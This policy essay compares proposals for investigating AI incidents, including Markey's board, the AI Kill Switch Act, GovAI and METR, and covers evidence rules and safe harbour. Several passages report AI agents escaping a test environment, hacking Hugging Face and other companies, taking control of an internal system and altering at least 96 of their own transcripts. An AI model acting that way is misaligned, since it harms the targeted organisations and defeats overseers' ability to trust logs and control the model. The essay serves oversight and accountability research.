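*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require independent safety audits from the AI developers they buy from, and explicit insurance for AI risks. These are still proposals, and there is little evidence that buyers have made a developer adopt an expensive safeguard. The closest precedent is Microsoft's security programme after the theft of government emails, when the US government was both a victim and a major customer. A private buyer has less reason to pay extra for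 safeguards that mainly protect other people.

Investors gained more influence on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic went public. Google's parent company and Meta were already publicly traded, but Anthropic depends far more on its AI models, so a serious incident could hurt its share price more. Shareholders could also sue if the company misled them about its safeguards, and an investigation that contradicted its public statements would be useful evidence.

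Insurers seem to take this risk seriously. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and officers from lawsuits. But shareholders' interests differ from the public's. A company can warn investors about a danger without fixing it, and investors may approve if the people at risk probably couldn't make the company pay.

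### Publicity

Publicity has been better at getting developers to disclose incidents than at getting them to make changes. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and emailed the notice to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner.

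A developer has more reason to be open if it expects the victim to publish. Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked five days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. In a separate case in October, agents that the evaluation company Trajectory Labs was testing tried to hack the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Both organisations published their own accounts, and Epoch proposed minimum standards for such tests, including prior consent and active monitoring (Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*).

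But victims can publish only what they notice. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected the break-ins, according to Cohen and colleagues.

Employees can add to the pressure by resigning, since skilled researchers are hard to replace. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control highly capable future AI, resigned and publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. His resignation drew attention to the problem but gave him no power over what the company did next.

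### Companies that nobody can persuade

All these pressures are weaker if a competitor refuses to make the same change, because that competitor may be able to charge less or release its models sooner. Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, even the most responsible company would be blamed for harm caused by the least responsible one. Careful developers therefore have a reason to want the others to improve. Nuclear operators had the same reason to police one another, but a regulator also oversaw them.

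Findings are even harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can improve its next version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Investigators might have to persuade thousands of users to act, many of them anonymous or too poor to be worth suing.

Liability also cannot cover the largest possible harms, because a developer cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that the most commercial insurance any company could get is about $20 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer, punitive damages would influence it only if courts awarded them after smaller accidents, when it could still pay.

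Neely, a business adviser, argues that markets build the safety record first and regulation later adopts what works. He points out that insurers funded Lloyd's Register, which assessed the safety of ships, and Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894, long before governments regulated either field. He is right that technical knowledge often develops this way. Britain's boiler inspectors also learned a great deal before Parliament required anyone to use their services.

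The boiler industry also shows the main weakness of this view, because most owners stayed outside the voluntary system and the insurers helped to delay a compulsory one. A rule may not reach the least careful company either, since somebody has to enforce it. But a company cannot avoid a rule just by declining to buy insurance or ignoring bad publicity.

For AI, the third premise is too strong if it means that only a rule can change a developer's behaviour. It has held up better as a claim about burdensome changes across the industry. No developer appears to have responded to an investigation into another company's incident with a change as burdensome as OpenAI's slowdown. Anthropic came closest when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, but looking for past break-ins is probably much less burdensome than slowing the development of new models.

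## Proposals for an AI investigation body

Since the break-ins of summer 2026, lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to investigate AI incidents independently of developers, and an older proposal has become more relevant. All of the proposals would give investigators access to more information than developers have volunteered. Once investigators find the cause, some proposals end with a published report, while others would let officials order the developer to fix its systems or shut them down.

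### Boards that could only report

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and that no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign fault or liability.

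This would correct several faults of the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members served part-time, had no subpoena power and had no protection when a new administration dismissed them. A president could still weaken the new board by leaving seats empty, as has happened on the Chemical Safety Board.

The bill's weak point is its list of incidents the board could examine. The list covers hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses in which somebody "narrowly averted" an unauthorised hack. The Hugging Face breach might not qualify unless the government treated the company as critical infrastructure, and it was not a near miss because the agents got in.

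In November, during a series of technology outages, lawmakers from both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta reported that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. Bipartisan support improves the board's chances, but any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

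Michelle Sipics, a fellow of the Aspen Policy Academy training programme, proposed a much smaller design in a guide for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, which exempts companies from certain rules while they test AI products under supervision. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* explains that when a product caused direct harm, officials, developers and industry experts would look for the root cause together. Companies in the sandbox would pledge to publish the findings.

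The pledge might have some effect, since a company that broke it would presumably risk losing its exemptions. But frontier developers don't have to join Utah's sandbox, and a definition based on direct harm leaves out near misses.

METR's proposal is about access rather than legal powers. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder lists what METR thinks those researchers need:

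- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data by an AI classifier, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers would retrain a model without certain parts of its training data to see whether the bad behaviour disappeared. Retraining a frontier-scale model would be extremely expensive, so they would probably have to use smaller models, which might not behave the same way.

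At OpenAI, METR's investigators got the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts, but they could not run the main model or study its training. METR has a stake in its own advice, because it would be an obvious choice for this kind of work. Still, the questions its investigators could not answer correspond to the access they did not get.

### Investigation with required repairs

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, made seven recommendations in September 2026. It wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing or a developer's internal use of a model. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. The developer would have to write a plan to fix the failure, someone would check that it had carried out the plan, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

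A compulsory repair plan falls between a recommendation and an order. The developer must act but chooses the remedy, which makes sense because it knows its systems best. How much this achieves depends on whether anyone can reject a weak plan. If nobody can, a developer could promise a training course for its engineers and keep that promise in full, much as hospitals do. But an official who can reject the plan until it is good enough has most of the power of a regulator.

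Ortega's 2025 proposal gives the agency that power openly by requiring developers to carry out its recommendations. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) justifies this by classing frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and certain dangerous biological research. It argues that if AI threatens national security in the same way, the government should have similar powers over it. But the regime would apply to AI systems after deployment, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an unreleased research model.

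The AI Kill Switch Act goes furthest of the House proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Under the bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), developers of the largest commercial systems would have to keep the ability to shut them down and report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

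In the earlier example, fines would have to reach $14 million to make a costly change worthwhile for the operator. A week of ordinary fines at the maximum rate would reach that amount, and the fine for a single day of defiance would exceed it. An order to slow or stop a system is a blunt way to get a repair, but a developer losing revenue has a strong reason to propose one.

Yet the act probably would not have applied to Hugging Face either. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began during such testing. Lawmakers presumably wanted to let developers provoke bad behaviour in tests. A better exclusion would end as soon as an agent accessed a computer outside the test.

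| Proposal | Open an investigation | Compel evidence | Compel a reply | Compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Yes, if the hack affects federal systems or critical infrastructure, and for some near misses | Yes, by subpoena | No duty reported | No |
| Aspen guide for Utah | Yes, within the state's sandbox | By agreement | By pledge to publish findings | No |
| METR | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent | No | No |
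| GovAI | Yes, for sufficiently serious cases | Developers must preserve specified data | Yes, through a repair plan | Partly, through checks that the developer carried out its plan |
| Ortega | Yes, after deployment | Yes, including the model | Yes | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No separate investigator; Homeland Security receives incident reports | Developers must preserve records | They must obey orders | Yes, by slowing or stopping a system |

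None of the designs combines an investigator independent of the regulator, a trigger that clearly covers internal tests and a way to compel change. Congress could combine all three by pairing Markey's board with something like Lieu's shutdown power and giving each to a different agency. It could also leave the country with weaker oversight than it has now. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas including incident reporting and outside audits. A federal board that could only publish reports would be a poor replacement for state laws with fines, even small ones. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version on November 19 that would keep state laws offering more protection.

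### Evidence that developers would have to keep

Unlike a plane crash, which leaves physical wreckage, an incident involving an AI agent leaves only the data that someone set up a computer to record. A law that let investigators demand evidence would therefore achieve little unless it, or another law, also specified what records developers must keep.

**Activity logs** record the agent's instructions, written reasoning, actions and results, with the time of each. They also need to identify which copy of the agent acted, because hundreds may work together, as they did against Hugging Face. Written reasoning can mislead because a model may leave out why it did something, but investigators can at least compare the reasoning with the agent's actions.

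**System documentation** shows what kind of agent was involved and what it was allowed to do. It includes the exact model version, how the developer trained the model, the agent's permissions, which safeguards were on, and who decided to switch off the others. Without this documentation, an investigator can describe what the agent did but can't explain the decisions that made it possible.

**Tool records** come from the systems that the agent used, such as a browser, a command line or another company's server. Investigators can check the activity logs against them. If an agent's transcript shows a harmless command but the server received a different one, somebody or something has altered the transcript. Agents had altered at least 96 of OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI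 later found that agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Hugging Face and the companies that run those platforms may hold records that a duty on OpenAI would not cover.

Developers would also have to store the logs where agents can add entries but cannot change old ones. They would need to keep the logs for some time, because incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic found a January break-in only in August, so a company that deleted its test records after 90 days would have lost the evidence. Keeping everything forever would be expensive, and keeping conversations with the public that long would be a serious privacy problem. A reasonable rule might require developers to keep records of risky tests for a year or two, and to stop all routine deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

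Lieu and Moran's bill would require developers to preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (the data a system transmits about its own operation), according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Preserving the weights would let an investigator run the same model again. GovAI also wants better attribution, so that a victim can tell whose agent broke in. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it didn't know that the agents were OpenAI's.

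### Safe harbour and the victims

An investigation body can only investigate incidents it hears about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that reports can come from users, victims and others who know of an incident. Lee Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on other industries in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* to argue for a mixed reporting system. But if the victim of a break-in has not noticed it, the developer may be the only one who can report it.

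Suppose disclosure would cost a developer D in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that somebody exposes the incident anyway, and it then pays D plus a penalty P for hiding it. It gains by reporting only when

q × (D + P) > D

If D is $10 million and q is one in three, staying silent costs about $3.3 million on average when there is no penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million for reporting to cost less than silence. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would raise the average cost of silence to only about $3.7 million.

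A safe harbour reduces the cost of disclosure for companies that report promptly and candidly. In the example, it would have to remove more than two-thirds of that cost to make disclosure worthwhile if there were no penalty for silence, but only a little more than half if the penalty were $5 million. The two measures therefore work best together. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which seems wise because nobody knows how much disclosure would cost a frontier developer.

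This protection could harm victims. A company whose systems an agent has wrecked may need the investigators' evidence to win damages, and lawsuits are one of the few pressures on a developer that has no regulator. The aviation rule, which protects the NTSB's conclusions but not the facts, is a workable compromise. For AI, a similar rule would protect interviews and the investigators' analysis, while courts could still order the developer to hand over its logs. Markey's bill would stop his board from assigning liability, but that alone would not stop a claimant from using the board's report as evidence before a jury.

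The compromise helps AI victims less than air crash victims, because the facts are harder to use. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and could reconstruct much of the attack, but a small business might not understand the logs. Publishing a full factual account would help. A safe harbour should also exclude companies that conceal evidence, and it should not reduce what a developer owes to people it has injured.

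### Expertise, secrets and speed

Sceptics doubt that a government board could understand AI systems without relying on the companies that built them. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers, but it writes its own conclusions and can run many tests on aircraft parts itself. An AI board would need the developer's computers to run a frontier model, and it would have to hire from the small group of people whom developers pay very well. Permanent technical staff, as in Markey's bill, would reduce this dependence but not remove it. Experts invited from a rival developer would add knowledge, but they would also introduce a new conflict of interest.

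Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit publication than to limit access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for incident information to reach "the right sets of actors". The Forum represents the largest developers, who would probably include fewer actors than the public would. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB can publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, after giving the company a chance to object. An AI board could follow the same procedure and make the final decision about redactions. Some details, such as a working method of attack, should stay secret no matter who owns them.

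Speed is a harder problem. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. When President Biden ordered the creation of the cyber board in 2021, critics also doubted that the NTSB's approach was quick enough, or suited to a field without comparable regulation, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*.

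Investigators can publish in stages. METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts, and the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on the Potomac helicopter route about six weeks into a year-long investigation. Many causes of an incident also remain after the model is replaced. Replacing OpenAI's research model in August would not have removed the impossible tasks from its hacking test or taught its on-call staff to recognise a warning. Findings about how training produced a behaviour are more likely to go out of date.

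### A board that only reassures

The most serious objection is that a board could make the public feel safer without changing what developers do. Legislators who had created one might also feel less need to pass rules. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), Republicans complain that federal agencies are not enforcing existing laws, and a new board with nothing to enforce would do little to address that complaint.

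Defenders reply that investigation bodies often start weak. Herr (2024), a cybersecurity policy researcher, told senators that the Cyber Safety Review Board was not in its final form and noted that the first American body to investigate air accidents dated from the 1920s. The comparison is fair, but aviation's investigators improved because Congress repeatedly revisited them over decades, while the cyber board lasted less than three years after it began work.

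A board can reduce the danger by publishing each refusal and using its evidence powers to check whether developers carry out the recommendations they accept. Its annual report would then list what developers had not done, though that alone would offer little reassurance. Congress could also set a date for deciding whether to add powers, so that it would have to vote if developers had adopted few recommendations. This would not guarantee a rule, as the long wait for ADS-B In shows, but it would make inaction more visible.

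### Hugging Face under a stronger investigator

Suppose that in June 2026 the United States had an investigation body with three of the four powers. It could open a case into any control incident, as NIST and its partner agencies define the term, compel evidence, and demand a public reply to its recommendations within 90 days. It would have no power over operations.

The evidence would improve most, because investigators would demand all the transcripts at the start instead of accepting them in batches, and a court could punish a false or incomplete answer. They would also order OpenAI to preserve the compromised system, the message board and the main model. OpenAI might still need weeks to assemble everything, and investigators would still have to check for gaps, as they had to in July. A subpoena also could not restore data that agents had already altered or supply data that nobody had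 recorded.

Investigators, rather than OpenAI, would set the questions. They could ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue on June 27, and ask managers to identify who approved the restart on July 7. They could examine whether the agents cooperated so readily because of their training. They could also decide which of the agents' output to publish.

They could then run the experiment that METR and Redwood Research could not. In a properly isolated environment, they would give the main model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without an explicit ban on leaving the test. If it tried to escape only when the task was impossible, correcting the test would remove much of the danger. If it also tried to escape from solvable tasks, or ignored the ban, the fault would lie more in its training, and a better test would just hide the problem. The experiment would be risky, since these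 agents had already escaped from one test environment.

The body would then make recommendations, which the real inquiry did not do. It could ask OpenAI to remove impossible tasks, send warnings about agents to senior staff, and let an outsider inspect the fixes before restarting a dangerous test. It could send the same list to Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company would have to respond publicly, and the investigators could return six months later to check whether the responses were true. No outsider has yet publicly checked OpenAI's promised changes, and this follow-up would fill that gap.

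The companies could still refuse. OpenAI would probably accept most of the list because it had already slowed its development, and any developer would want a test that worked. A competitor that had suffered no accident might decline to spend 20% more on computing for extra monitoring. The body could publish the refusal and explain why the monitoring mattered, but the competitor would keep the savings. Developers in China might not reply, because an American subpoena would be hard to enforce there.

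The restart in July shows the remaining gap most clearly. On July 5 OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system, which would count as a control incident. If the law had required a report within 72 hours, as New York's soon will, OpenAI would have had to file it by July 8, a day after it restarted the tests and five days before Hugging Face shut the agents out. A call from investigators might have alerted the leaders who did not know about the message board, and those leaders might have stopped the tests themselves. If they had continued, the investigators could have asked for the logs but could not have ordered OpenAI to turn the agents off.
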